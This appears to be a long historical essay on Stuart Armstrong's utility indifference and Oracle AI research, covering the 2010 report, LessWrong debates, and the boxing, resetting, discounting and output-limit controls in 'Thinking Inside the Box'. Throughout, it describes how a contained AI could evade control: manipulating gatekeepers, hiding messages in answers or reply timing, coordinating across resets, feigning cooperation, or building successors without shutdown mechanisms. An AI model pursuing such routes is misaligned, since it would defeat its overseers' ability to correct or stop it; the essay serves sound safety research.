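*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), a technical report, concerns the AI's motives. Armstrong imagines a guard with a detonator, ready to blow up the AI if it turns against people. An AI that knows about the explosives will plan to seize them or the guard. But if it didn't care whether the explosives went off, it would probably leave them alone, since every extra step makes a plan more likely to fail.

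In a LessWrong post on the same idea, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, Armstrong supposed that a takeover fails 2% of the time if the AI also neutralises the guard and 1% of the time if it ignores him. If the explosives work 99% of the time once the guard presses the button, and the AI values success at 1 and both failure and destruction at 0, then neutralising the guard is worth 0.98 and ignoring him is worth 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. If the AI values destruction at 1 as well, ignoring him is worth 0.99, so the AI ignores him and the explosives destroy it about 98% of the time.

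The builders of a real AI would not know what utility it assigns to a takeover. (If they did, Armstrong notes, they would just set it to zero or minus infinity.) He therefore connects the detonator to a random event, X, such as a quantum measurement, and makes the AI indifferent to its outcome. X is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the explosives go off if it is 1. The builders set p very close to 1.

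Let u be the AI's original utility function. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Call the ones where X gives 1 the set E1, and the ones where it gives 0 the set E0. U(E1) and U(E0) are the expected utilities of the two sets, each calculated as if the AI were certain to end up in that set. The new utility function, v, is the same as u except in the worlds of E1, where

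v = u − U(E1) + U(E0).

The expected value of v over E1 is U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0), which is U(E0), so the two outcomes are now equally good.

For example, suppose the AI expects a utility of 10 if X gives 0 and nothing if X gives 1. With p at 0.5, it expects 5. If it could tamper with the device and cut p to 0.1, it would expect 0.9 × 10 = 9, a gain of 4. The correction adds 10 to the utility of every world where X gives 1, so the AI expects 10 whatever p is and gains nothing by tampering. Because all of those worlds gain the same amount, the AI still ranks them against one another as before.

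The correction must be calculated separately for each history. Armstrong first used one average for all worlds where X gives 1 and another for those where X gives 0, and Bostrom found the flaw. Suppose there are two equally likely histories. In the first, the AI gets 2 if X gives 0 and nothing if X gives 1. In the second, it gets nothing either way. The average is 1 when X gives 0 and 0 when X gives 1, so the correction adds 1 to both worlds where X gives 1. If the AI then learns that it is in the first history, it expects 2 if X gives 0 and 1 if X gives 1, so it is no longer indifferent to X. Separate corrections add 2 in the first history and nothing in the second, so nothing the AI learns before X can make it prefer one outcome.

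Armstrong proves that an AI maximising v makes the same decisions before X whatever the value of p. It plans as though the explosives will fail, even though it calculates that they will probably go off. He recommends using a quantum measurement for X because the probabilities of its outcomes stay fixed. If the AI could work out beforehand that X was certain to give 1, the correction would depend on the value of impossible worlds, and the calculation would divide zero by zero.

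He was less confident about an AI that rewrites itself. It will probably replace one indifferent utility function with another, since it has no obvious reason to remove the correction. But it might, for instance, raise the value of defecting in worlds where the measurement never happens, which the correction doesn't affect.

### Objections on LessWrong

Several readers of the post complained that Armstrong had assumed the hard part was already solved. They argued that if the builders can read the AI's utility function, they can check whether it favours good outcomes, and if they can't read it, they can't correct it. Armstrong replied that knowing what a function is differs completely from knowing whether its results will be good. He is right, since a person can know the rules for scoring a game of Go, which fit on a page, without knowing which move will win. But his method needs an explicit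 utility function, and one reader doubted that a working AI would contain it as a separate piece of code. Armstrong's reply doesn't help with an AI that has learned its goals from feedback and stores them in a form nobody can read.

Another reader tried to exploit the corrected function with a lottery ticket that wins 99 with probability 1% and otherwise loses 1, so its average value is zero. The AI buys the ticket and arranges to be destroyed if the ticket loses. It then survives only if the ticket wins, so survival is worth 99. If the correction makes death worth as much as survival, the AI can expect 99 whatever happens. Armstrong answered that the correction compares only worlds with the same history up to X. By the time the detonator fires, the ticket has already lost in both E1 and E0, so death is worth −1. The reader withdrew the objection. The confusion arose partly because the post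 had grouped worlds by what the AI could observe, and an AI can avoid looking at the result of a lottery. The report groups worlds by their actual history.

A third commenter suggested changing the AI's beliefs instead, so that it was certain X would give 0. Armstrong agreed that the behaviour would be the same, but he didn't want a superintelligence to believe impossible things and perhaps work out who had tampered with it. The commenter then argued that even an AI that ignored the explosives would avoid alarming the guard, because he might have other ways to stop it, such as calling the power station. It would seem cooperative until it could defeat every countermeasure at once. Armstrong conceded that the explosives might make little difference, though the AI might deal with the other countermeasures first and so give people some time.

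Armstrong was just as modest in a later thread, *Utility indifference 2010 by FHI researcher*, where he called the method "nothing like a complete solution". One reader thought an indifferent AI might as well blow itself up. Armstrong answered that it would press the detonator only if it had some separate reason to, such as being promised a dollar. He accepted that the explosives no longer deter the AI from misbehaving, and suggested adding a second, unconnected set that it isn't indifferent to.

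### An oracle indifferent to its readers

In both threads Armstrong said the idea might be more useful for an oracle. The builders would send each answer through a quantum process that has a tiny chance of erasing it before anyone reads it. They would then make the oracle indifferent to whether the answer is erased, by adjusting its utility in worlds where people read the answer to match its utility in worlds where they don't. The oracle would then choose each answer as though nobody would read it.

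Suppose an oracle scores 1 for a correct answer and 10 for getting control of a data centre. It can tell the truth or tell a lie that has an even chance of persuading its readers to hand over the data centre. Before the correction, the lie is worth almost 5 and the truth is worth 1. After the correction, each answer is worth only what it would score if it were erased. An erased lie persuades nobody and scores 0, but an erased truth is still correct and scores 1, so the oracle tells the truth. It no longer has any reason to manipulate people through its answers, even if its builders don't know its other goals.

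This works only if something other than a reader decides whether the answer is correct. If the score depends on a reader's approval, an erased answer gets no score, and the oracle has no incentive to give a good answer rather than nonsense. The correction also covers only the effects of reading the answer. An oracle that could break into the data centre would have the same incentive to do so as before, so the method also needs a box. An honest answer can still lead to disaster, since the oracle is indifferent to what people do with it. Armstrong later developed the idea into a design called the counterfactual oracle.

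### Later objections

Five years later Armstrong co-wrote *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a paper on the weaknesses of such methods. It calls an AI corrigible if the AI cooperates when its creators step in to correct it, and it studies an AI with a shutdown button. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists the paper's requirements: the AI should shut down when someone presses the button, not prevent or cause the button press, ensure that any new agents it creates are also corrigible, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. According to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), the 2015 paper proves that the designs it considers fail the requirement about new agents. The 2015 paper's abstract describes the problem as "wide-open".

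A LessWrong reader had raised the same difficulty about the explosives. Armstrong replied that an indifferent AI would build indifferent successors, since it had no reason to make them care about something it didn't care about itself. But it also has no reason to give them a working detonator, and if a successor takes slightly fewer resources to build without one, an AI that maximises utility will leave it out. The Arbital wiki article *Utility indifference* includes the missing condition in its definition of the problem by requiring that the AI *want* to preserve the switch.

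Replacing the quantum event with a person causes another problem, because a person's decision can depend on how the AI's project is going. Suppose there is an even chance that the project will be worth 10 or nothing, and the AI can arrange for its operator to press the button exactly when the project fails. Every world without a press is then worth 10. If the builders use that average to compensate the AI for a press, it expects 10 instead of 5, so it has a reason to manipulate the operator. This is the same trick as in the lottery example, and Armstrong's version avoids it because X has the same probability after every history.

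Other definitions of the compensation fail differently. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version in which shutting down gives the AI whatever it would expect to receive once it has reached the point where someone presses the button. The AI may still avoid reaching that point, or turn itself into an agent without a button. *Human Control* (2023) proves that indifference ensures shutdown under certain conditions, including that the human stays vigilant and can still shut down any agents the AI has built. But an indifferent AI doesn't prepare for a shutdown, so it may build agents that nobody can stop.

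In 2016, Armstrong and Laurent Orseau replied by changing how an AI learns, so that repeated interruptions do not distort what it learns. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that their guarantee covers only some learning algorithms and holds only in the long run, and it still counts designing a stably indifferent agent as an unsolved problem. The objection about successors has less force against a well-boxed oracle, because the oracle can build things outside the box only through its readers, and it plans as if it had no readers.

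### Resetting and discounting

Armstrong's 2010 report lists in its references an upcoming paper called "Oracle AI" by Armstrong, Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, and Sandberg, so the article was already planned by then. The printed version doesn't list Ord as an author, but it credits him with suggesting that the oracle be reset after each answer.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* ranks resetting the oracle above running it inside layers of simulated computers and above limiting the information it receives. To reset an oracle, its keepers save a copy before they ask anything and restore that copy once they have the answer, so the oracle has no memory of earlier conversations. An oracle that remembered them could answer honestly for a year while learning which of its keepers is in debt or grieving, and then use what it had learned.

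Resetting the oracle doesn't help if a single answer is enough to do the damage. It also leaves the keepers' memories intact, and their next question may reveal what the oracle told them last time. An oracle could put a phrase in one answer that a later copy would recognise when a keeper repeated it. The copies all start from the same state, so they can work out the same plan again without remembering it. Resetting also means the keepers have to explain a long problem from the beginning every time.

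Resetting the oracle removes the memory it needs for a long plan, but not its motive for making one. To weaken that motive, the builders can make the oracle discount the future heavily. "Thinking Inside the Box" credits this idea to Carl Shulman's 2010 Singularity Institute paper, "Omohundro's 'Basic AI Drives' and Catastrophic Risks". If a reward loses half its value with every hour of delay, a takeover that needs 24 hours and yields a million points is worth 1,000,000 / 2^24 now, or about 0.06 points. The oracle therefore prefers to give a correct answer worth 1 point immediately. The comparison comes out the same an hour later, so the oracle keeps putting off the takeover.

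The protection fails if the reward is large enough or the plan is quick enough. A takeover worth a billion points would be worth about 60 now, and one worth a million that took only an hour would be worth 500,000. The builders would have to cap what the oracle can gain, or know how fast it could act. Heavy discounting also makes the oracle give little weight to slow harm. Even if its utility function penalises deaths, a drug that kills patients ten years later barely lowers its utility today. It also has little reason to spend a week on a hard question when it can give a poor answer now.

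## 2011 to early 2012: the draft, the conference paper and the LessWrong threads

The paper that Armstrong had listed as forthcoming in 2010 existed as a long draft by late 2011. On 4 October he gave a talk in Greece called "Thinking inside the box: using and controlling a dangerous Oracle AI". In a LessWrong discussion that began on 3 December, he linked a PDF of the draft on Sandberg's website, and a commenter mentioned liking his "new paper".

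Armstrong refers readers to the draft three times in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, the shorter paper he wrote for the conference volume. He says the draft analyses all the methods of control more thoroughly. He also takes from it a ranking of ways to limit what the oracle knows and remembers, and points to it for details of more exotic ideas, such as utility indifference and "proxy measures of human survival" (measurable stand-ins for whether people are still alive). The conference paper therefore summarises a draft that already existed. Its bibliography dates the draft to 2011 but describes it as accepted by *Minds and Machines*, so either the journal had provisionally accepted it or Armstrong updated the entry after his talk.

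The abstract in Oxford's record for *Thinking inside the box* probably comes from the draft. It presents the oracle as "one particular approach" to a general problem that had proved considerably harder than expected.

### The conference in Thessaloniki

The conference on the Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence (PT-AI) met at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki on 3 and 4 October 2011. Vincent Müller organised it, and PT-AI's website lists Bostrom as an invited speaker and a programme committee member. PT-AI's *Program* (2011) schedules Armstrong for half an hour on the second day, including about ten minutes for discussion. Sandberg chaired the session. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy spoke on safety engineering for AI in the same room just before Armstrong, and Bostrom spoke on "the control problem" that afternoon.

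In *Report for "The Reasoner"*, Müller (2011) counted 52 speakers and described two camps. One asked which mental properties intelligence requires and whether machines could have them. The other, in which he placed Bostrom, looked for more intelligent behaviour without aiming at mental properties. Much of the discussion took place in the first camp, though Müller noticed that talk of a "singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence, was becoming more respectable.

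Armstrong's paper suits such an audience. He takes no position on how likely superhuman AI is and assumes only that nobody has shown it to be impossible. In a footnote, he answers people who think a mind needs a body by saying that an AI could have one inside its box and still deal with the outside world only through questions.

The invited papers went into a special issue of *Minds and Machines* in May 2012. The other papers, including Armstrong's, went into a book that Springer published that September with a 2013 copyright date. The computer science bibliography dblp lists his chapter on pages 335 to 347, half the length of the journal article. The journal accepted the longer article in the same month that the special issue came out, so it seems to have reached the journal separately.

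### From the power of AI to the case for a box

Armstrong starts with what a machine of roughly human ability could do. If it thought a thousand times faster than a person, it would have nearly 17 hours of thinking time for every minute its keeper waited for a reply. Its owners could train it once in each skill and then copy it. They could also save a copy when it was most motivated and restore that state whenever its motivation dropped. Copies with different skills could form a committee that shared information faster than any human one. Armstrong calls this a super-committee and takes the idea from Shulman. He adds that evolution made people better at social tasks than at technical ones, so a machine that matched their social skills would probably be far better than them at science.

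He then imagines this machine in a box with only a text channel and asks whether people would be safe. He thinks not, mainly because of social engineering, which means persuading or deceiving people into doing something. He cites Yudkowsky's three wins in five AI-box games, and says that most people can think of three or four plausible ways out, so the oracle would think of those and better ones. He argues that an altruistic gatekeeper is no protection, because the oracle can offer an end to poverty, war and disease. It could also supply technology that has a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody dares to turn it off.

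Even if an oracle can always talk its way out, Armstrong thinks it would be too extreme to focus on preventing general AI instead, partly because he doubts that the world would give up AI research. A good physical box at least leaves persuasion as the oracle's only way to escape, and it removes the many options a machine with a factory would have. He adds that a safe oracle should be easier to build than a safe AI that acts, and that its builders can combine the box with other methods of control.

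He sorts those methods into three groups. Capability control limits the oracle's actions, information and output. Motivational control shapes its goals. The third group, "checks and balances", is meant to catch an oracle that is starting to behave dangerously. Armstrong expects little from more study of capability control, because people probably already know how to do it. He also expects little from more study of checks and balances, which he finds too uncertain to rely on.

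Armstrong sees more room for improvement in controlling an oracle's motivation. Training an oracle with rewards is much easier than writing a utility function that would make it safe. However, finding out what a trained oracle has learned is much harder than checking that a machine follows a written function, and the oracle may also learn that manipulating its trainers earns rewards. Armstrong calls the whole survey "a generally discouraging exercise", though he thinks a few good ideas could bring quick progress because so few people have studied the subject.

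### Hitler, Gandhi and description length

Armstrong uses a thought experiment to argue that a safe oracle is easier to build than a safe AI that acts in the world. He lists groups with very different aims, including libertarians, communists, Kantians, neo-Nazis and advocates of free love. To make an AI that acts in the world safe by its own standards, each group would have to give it most of the group's values, so each would build a different machine. But if they built oracles, he argues, they would all want an AI that stays in its box and answers questions accurately.

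Armstrong uses Kolmogorov complexity to suggest how much easier the oracle is. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than list them. "Stay in the box and answer accurately" looks short by this measure, while a full account of what Gandhi wanted for the world would be long. Armstrong concludes that a safe general AI is "many orders of magnitude harder", but he says readers need not take the argument too literally.

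A longer specification isn't necessarily harder to meet, because builders don't choose their designs at random. If they did, each extra bit they had to get right would halve their chance of success, and a specification 100 bits longer would be about 10^30 times harder to meet. A telephone directory is long but easy to copy, while a one-page proof may take centuries to find. Armstrong himself notes that training can give a program complex concepts that nobody has fully specified.

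An oracle also takes longer to describe than it seems. Later in the paper, Armstrong explains what programmers would have to define before an oracle could follow a rule about staying in its box. The definition of "the oracle" has to cover altered copies of its code and any group of programs that together behave as it would. The definition of "staying in" has to allow waste heat to leave the box but forbid building a laser to blast the outside. The rules also have to still apply if the oracle discovers a new physics in which electrons don't exist.

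He even writes that the friendliness problem for an oracle is "not much simpler" than for other AIs. This fits his earlier claim only if a "safe" oracle is one that needs a box and other safeguards, rather than one whose goals would be harmless without them. That lower standard is easier to meet, partly because the box provides some of the safety.

### The replies on LessWrong

Armstrong retold the argument on LessWrong on 3 December 2011 in a comic dialogue, "Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI, in a nutshell". A television moderator asks the dead Hitler and Gandhi what each would want from a superintelligence that acts, and each begins an endless list. When the moderator asks about an oracle, they answer in unison. The post has 61 comments, according to the LessWrong wiki. One reader suspected that people were voting it down because Armstrong had repeated an old point without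 addressing earlier objections to it.

Several readers argued that the two men's agreement proved little, because they could also have agreed on "Obey my commands" for an AI that acts, and that is about as specific as the instruction to the oracle. Armstrong answered that this would define a genie, but not a safe one. He thought a genie would be about as hard to build as an oracle. A safe genie would have to follow the intentions behind its commands, and he guessed that it would need to be Friendly. An oracle shares some of this difficulty, because it also has to understand what its users intend if its answers are to be of much use.

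The word "accurately" drew a sharper objection. One commenter imagined a user who demands an accurate answer to how to minimise future human deaths, and an oracle that tells him to insert a certain gene into his DNA. Other readers pointed out that everyone now alive will die eventually, so the surest way to reduce future deaths is to stop people from having children, and an answer that sterilises humanity would be perfectly accurate. Armstrong agreed that accuracy was a challenge, rephrased the aim as "informatively mostly accurate", and linked to the draft.

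His rephrasing weakens the argument, because what counts as informative depends on what the user cares about. Gandhi would want his oracle to mention that a plan would kill a million strangers, while Hitler might consider that a distraction. Their oracles would then need different rules about what to mention, and those rules would contain some of the values Armstrong hoped to leave out.

Other commenters thought the danger had only moved into the questions. In one example, a manufacturer asks how to make paperclips and receives designs for an AI that makes as many as possible, whatever the harm. He then asks for a method he would be willing to use and receives designs for the same kind of AI, made to look harmless. Someone replied that users would make a habit of asking about consequences before acting. A critic objected that an action has too many consequences to list, and that an oracle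 can't pick out the important ones unless it already understands human values.

Follow-up questions would still help with an honest oracle that takes requests literally. A user who asked how many children would be born after everyone had the gene would learn enough to abandon the plan. Follow-ups would help much less if the oracle had a different goal. One reader who favoured them admitted that an unlucky user might ask how to carry out the plan and be told to email a laboratory with a "strangely compelling argument", which the user would then read.

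Hitler could also ask the oracle for a bioweapon. One reply was that each side would want the other's oracle to refuse certain questions, but all sides would want much the same things from their own. This supports the claim that both men would order the same machine, but not that the machine is safe. Another commenter argued that if every side wants a copy of the same oracle, rather than one with a different design, even enemies have a reason to work together on making it safe.

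People also disputed the other half of the argument, that an AI that acts must have one group's values. Yudkowsky had tried to avoid choosing one group's values with coherent extrapolated volition, his plan for an AI that acts on people's idealised wishes. Armstrong replied that if such an AI started from the wishes of Hitler and Gandhi, nobody could predict its attitude to violence, and an unpredictable result would probably be bad. Others answered that the result would at least be some subset of human values, and that if the method captured what people cared about, they could know the result would be good without knowing what it was. Armstrong questioned that condition with a one-word reply, "If", but conceded that the outcome would probably be better than a universe full of paperclips.

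### Other people's AIs

Some readers asked what a safe oracle would be for, since it would not stop a careless group from building an AI that acts. One commenter noted that Hitler and Gandhi would start disagreeing again if the oracle's owners used it to help design a Friendly AI. Another thought oracles should be a last resort.

Armstrong said he would agree if there were infinite time, but he saw little chance of anyone solving the problem of Friendly AI before disaster struck. He thought it more plausible to build a safe oracle first and then use it to help design a Friendly AI. He argued that people are much better at correcting errors than at preventing them. An oracle that predicted what a proposed design would do could show them the errors in time. His critic asked why an unrestricted AI couldn't work out what people meant by "friendly" if an oracle could. Armstrong answered that the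 oracle might be limited to easier or fully specified questions. Such an oracle could check parts of a design, but people would still have to decide what the design was for.

In another forum exchange he described a narrower aim. He wanted projects that would otherwise build a dangerous AI to build an oracle instead, but he was not recommending oracles to anyone else. There might then be a period when people were still alive, knew superintelligence was possible, and could be persuaded to take safety seriously. They could also run experiments, whereas a Friendly AI designed purely from theory would have to work the first time. He expected the approach to help most if AI improved at a moderate speed. If it improved slowly, people would have moved on from oracles before machines became dangerous.

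One critic asked how long this period would last, since others would soon learn how to build oracles and might fail to contain them or might turn them into AIs that act. Another worried that safety guidelines for oracles would make it harder to argue against building general AI at all, because researchers might think that following the guidelines had solved the problem. Armstrong replied that, in his experience, getting AI researchers to admit that there might be safety issues was over 90% of the battle. He was helping to organise a conference with some of them and expected to learn more about their reactions.

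### Asking LessWrong for safe questions

In *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, Armstrong (2012) told readers on 27 January that FHI wanted their ideas. He let them interpret the request as narrowly or broadly as they liked, and the post received 41 comments.

A reader, novalis, suggested adding a limit to each question, such as a total of 100 kilowatt-hours of energy, enough to run a 500-watt computer for 200 hours. Another reader, saturn, replied that energy spreads out but never disappears, so somebody has to define which energy counts as consumed. Armstrong pointed out that the oracle could spend its allowance on creating a new entity that did the work and brought back the answer. Novalis thought the word "total" would prevent this. Armstrong replied that even a tiny action eventually influences the world by more than 100 kilowatt-hours, so there is no clear boundary between such an influence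 and deliberate manipulation. This is the hard-drive problem from *Dreams of Friendliness*, which another commenter linked.

A limit on computing is easier to define. Novalis noted that programmers can calculate an upper bound for many search methods in advance, so they don't need to measure the resources each check uses. This would probably be enough for an ordinary program that halts at the bound, but an oracle seeking a better answer than the bound allows has a reason to get round it.

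Others wanted answers that people could check. A commenter called asr proposed asking for proofs both in English and in a form that a computer can verify, so that nobody has to trust whoever wrote them. But the computer confirms only that the conclusion follows from the premises, so people would have to define "Friendly" mathematically before they could ask for a proof that a design is Friendly. The English version would also give the oracle a chance to persuade its readers.

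Another suggestion was to include questions with known answers, so that the oracle could never tell a test from a real request. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong warns against specific test questions, because an oracle that recognised one might answer it differently. He would ask only questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time, and once the oracle had answered, randomly choose which answers to check. If it lied in 1% of its answers, a thousand checks would have only a 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, chance of finding no lie. But an oracle that told one lie in a million answers, which might be all it needed, would have a 99.9% chance of passing the same number of checks.

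Several people wanted to ask the oracle how to use it. Manfred suggested, "What could we do that would make it safer for us to operate you?" Another reader would ask which questions he should ask, judged by his own values, and someone joked that the answer might be that very question. Bostrom had made a similar suggestion on SL4 in 2005 about the "Last Judge", the person who approves or vetoes an AI's plan for the world. He said questioners who worried about that responsibility could ask the oracle for advice on it. These questions are useful only if the oracle answers honestly, which is part of what its keepers need to find out.

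One commenter proposed a way to detect misunderstandings before they did harm. The keepers would prepare a list that included "What is 1+1?" and questions about whether the oracle would need more than certain amounts of time, power or matter, and ask the oracle which item it would answer first. If it chose the one about using more than 10^27 atoms, roughly the number in ten kilograms of water, they would know it had misunderstood them. Another reader objected that unless the answer was 1+1, asking would already have caused trouble. The proposer conceded that an oracle might misread even the grammar of the request.

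### Why some readers rejected the question

In one of the two highest-rated comments, FAWS asked why it mattered whether a single oracle was safe when somebody else would eventually build an unfriendly AI. FAWS argued that if the plan was to ask the oracle how to stop such an AI or how to build a Friendly one, people should find out whether they could ask those questions safely. By comparison, FAWS wrote, questions that would "only save a few million lives" hardly mattered.

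Wei Dai, a computer engineer and a regular on the forum, called it "a really bad question" because safety depends on the whole system, including the oracle's design, its utility function, the knowledge people give it, the containment, the questions, and what people do with the answers. James Miller's example supports this view. He wondered whether an oracle asked for the sum of 1 and 1 might use all the resources it could get to look for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic. Someone replied that no company would build such a machine, since its customers would want good answers in a reasonable time. That reply also supports Wei Dai's view, because it relies on the oracle's design to make the question safe.

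A reader called fiddlemath, who thought that most of the comments avoided the question, restated it more exactly. If the builders have proved that nothing leaves the machine except its answers, but don't know whether it is honest or shares their interests, what can they ask it? Another commenter found this contradictory, because an oracle was supposed to aim to answer accurately. People were again using "oracle" in two senses, and when someone asked for an agreed definition, Armstrong did not provide one.

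In Fiddlemath's version, the builders could, for example, ask for the prime factors of a large number. These leave little room for persuasion, and anyone can check them by multiplying. Such questions could be valuable, but they would not meet FAWS's objection, because the answers wouldn't tell anyone how to stop an unfriendly AI.

### Other proposals on the forum

Besides Armstrong's posts, the LessWrong wiki lists threads that the users Karl and jacobt started in April 2011 and February 2012. In March 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then led the Singularity Institute, published a taxonomy based on an old draft by Daniel Dewey. He separated oracles that pursue goals from systems that have none and, in his view, are not really AIs. The second group includes question-answerers, advisors that recommend what people should do, and predictors like the one Shane had proposed in 2008.

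Muehlhauser's account of the first group contradicts Armstrong's argument. He held that an oracle with goals can affect the world so strongly through its answers that it is safe only if its goals are fully compatible with human ones. On this view, its builders would need a full specification of human values, so Hitler and Gandhi would disagree about the oracle too.

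## 2012: the methods of control set out in the journal article

*Thinking Inside the Box* is mostly about partial safeguards, which would achieve little if Muehlhauser was right that an oracle with goals is safe only when those goals are fully compatible with human ones. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom describe a simple oracle, consider how people might misuse or mismanage it, and then look for ways a very intelligent machine could get round each method of control.

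"Thinking Inside the Box" doesn't need to assume that anyone builds a hostile machine. It points out in a footnote that people want many things at once, including survival, autonomy, pleasure and good company, and want each of them satisfied to some extent. It says a motive picked at random would completely disregard far more than half of these. For example, an AI that cared only about human survival might keep everyone alive and sedated.

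### The assumed machine and the problem of accuracy

The oracle in the article runs on a physical machine of limited size, such as a computer. Its operators can shut it down and restart it without destroying the machine, and its background knowledge is in a separate read-only module that they can connect or disconnect. These assumptions make the later methods possible because operators can build walls around a machine of limited size, reset one that restarts easily, and use a detachable module to choose what the oracle knows. An AI spread across thousands of networked computers would be much harder to control in these ways.

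The oracle also has to answer accurately, which the authors consider AI-complete, or about as hard as building a general AI. A question in ordinary language leaves out most of what the person wants. Someone who asks how to end malaria in Ghana within five years doesn't add that Ghanaians should still be living there afterwards. To fill such gaps correctly for any question, a machine would need to know about as much about the world and people as a general AI does.

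Building an oracle therefore means building a general AI and restricting what it does. According to *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group, Bostrom likewise thought in his 2014 book that people who could make a good oracle could probably make a generally capable AI too. If so, the restriction lasts only as long as everyone with access to the design wants to keep it.

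Some questions have no single accurate answer. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) discusses "performativity", in which an oracle's advice changes the outcome it concerns. Suppose the owners ask whether a shaky bank will survive the year and publish the reply. If the oracle predicts failure, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it predicts survival, they stay calm and the bank survives. Either answer would be accurate, so rewarding accuracy gives the oracle no reason to prefer one, and any other motive it has can decide whether the bank survives.

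### The users and their questions

The people around the oracle are a danger even when the machine works as designed. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, the shorter conference paper, Armstrong expects an oracle to guess each person's weaknesses and to exploit rivalries and flaws in institutions. A committee of gatekeepers protects against one weak member, but it also gives the oracle rivalries to exploit. The oracle might tell each of two members separately that the other planned to use it for himself.

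An honest oracle could also serve bad owners. It would give whoever controlled it a great advantage, and *Thinking Inside the Box* cites a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan on the threat of totalitarian government. Competition adds to the danger because nearly every precaution takes time. If one laboratory spends a month checking each answer and its rival acts on answers the same day, the rival may win. The careful laboratory then has a reason to check less, even if everyone in it understands the risk.

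The article also discusses which questions to ask. Even a true answer can do harm, and the authors cite Bostrom's paper "Information Hazards" on this subject. A correct recipe for a new virus, for example, is more dangerous than a wrong one. Narrow technical questions, such as how strong an alloy is, have some advantages because people can often test the answers and the oracle doesn't have to predict how anyone will behave. Questions about social policy require such predictions, and an oracle that predicts people well enough to advise a government can probably also predict what would persuade its keepers.

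An oracle's owners might try to protect themselves by asking what would happen if they followed its advice. A critic on LessWrong had objected that an oracle can't pick out the consequences that matter unless it already understands human values. Grace, one of the people thanked in the article, saw a similar difficulty when she discussed previews from AIs that carry out commands. An AI can point out a detail if it suspects people might object to it, but it has no reason to mention the detail if it is wrong about what they value and doesn't know how it is wrong.

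### Restricting what the oracle can do

Capability control has a physical and an epistemic branch. Physical controls are meant to leave the oracle no way to affect the world except through its answers. In the conference paper, Armstrong's examples include a metal cage that blocks radio signals, a concrete bunker and explosives that a gatekeeper can set off. The oracle should have no limbs and little or no control over anything with moving parts, so that it can't start manufacturing things. He trusts "dumb" precautions more than clever ones, because an oracle without limbs could not kick down a wall but might hack an advanced electronic lock by blinking a light at it.

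He thinks builders should use such measures in every case, even though an AI could still try to persuade people. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* cites the article for the view that isolating an oracle offers little guarantee of safety if the oracle's goals conflict with its users' goals. This fairly describes the authors' view of isolation by itself, though they still think it is worth having.

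### Restricting what it can say and know

Armstrong thinks the most useful epistemic method of capability control, the kind that deals with information, is to limit the oracle's output. If it can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", it will take much longer to persuade anyone to do anything. He warns that every further answer gives it another chance to pass on a secret message. Letting it give a probability to three figures increases the risk, though its users may then need fewer follow-up questions.

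Information theory measures this trade-off in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. A reply chosen from N possibilities carries at most log2(N) bits, so a choice among three carries at most about 1.6 bits. A probability given to three decimal places has about a thousand possible values, so it carries up to about 10 bits, roughly six times as much.

If a hidden message uses only 26 letters and a space, each character has 27 possibilities. Three answers with three options each can form 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 patterns, so the oracle needs three answers to spell one character and would need 60 for a message of 20 characters. Two characters have 27 × 27 = 729 combinations, which fit within the thousand values of a single probability, so the same message would take only ten probabilities.

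These limits hold only if the users see nothing but the answers. If an oracle could also choose among a thousand reply delays that its users could tell apart, it would add another 10 bits to every "yes". Its keepers could prevent this by releasing answers at fixed times. A harder problem is that bits measure the amount of information in an answer, not its importance. A false "yes" to "Is this vaccine safe?" carries no more than 1.6 bits but could kill millions of people.

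Armstrong similarly writes that restricting the output doesn't stop an oracle from manipulating people through the content of its answers and so steering human development. The restriction slows down persuasion that needs many words, but it does little against an oracle that is trying to influence one particular decision and waits until somebody asks about it. Five years later, *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) looked at oracles with a motive to manipulate their users in this way.

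The epistemic branch also includes resetting the oracle after each run and the more unusual idea of surrounding it with fake levels of reality. The oracle would run on a simulated computer inside another simulated computer, so an apparent escape might lead only to another layer of the test. The article cites Bostrom's paper "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?", which considers the same possibility for humans.

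Suppose the oracle values a real escape at 100, staying at 20, and being caught and deleted at 0. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that the exit leads to another layer, where its keepers will delete it, trying to escape is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so it stays. If it puts that chance at 70%, trying to escape is worth 30, so it leaves. The method depends on a belief that the keepers can influence but can't easily measure. Armstrong thinks the method is useful if the oracle is a highly technical machine that answers highly technical questions. Questions about alloys reveal little about who is asking, but many questions about elections and family law might convince the oracle that there is a real society outside.

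Keepers could also limit what goes into the oracle, but Armstrong expects less from this because a superintelligence can deduce a great deal from any question. A question about a cure for sickle-cell disease, for example, reveals that the people asking have blood, genes and a reason to fear death. He supports the point with Kolmogorov complexity, the measure he also used in the Hitler and Gandhi argument. No method can compute it for all data, but a superintelligence could estimate it better than people can. The superintelligence would therefore find patterns in their questions that they had missed, and they could not know how much they had told it.

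### Shaping what the oracle wants

Armstrong saw the most room for progress in motivational control, which he calls a problem of "reverse ethics". In ethics, people usually start from principles and work out how to behave. The oracle's builders already know roughly how it should behave, which is to stay in the box, answer truthfully and not plot against them, and they have to find motives that would lead it to behave that way. If they succeeded completely, they would have a Friendly AI. Unlike Muehlhauser, Armstrong thinks partial success would still make an oracle safer, because its builders can add the other methods of control.

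The most obvious approach is to give the oracle rules. Armstrong thinks rules could be the most secure method of motivational control if programmers can define every term in them. He compares the difficulty of doing this to the legend of the golem of Prague and to the experience of parents, who have to refine their rules for every special case. The article also cites "Runaround", Isaac Asimov's 1942 story about a robot governed by fixed laws.

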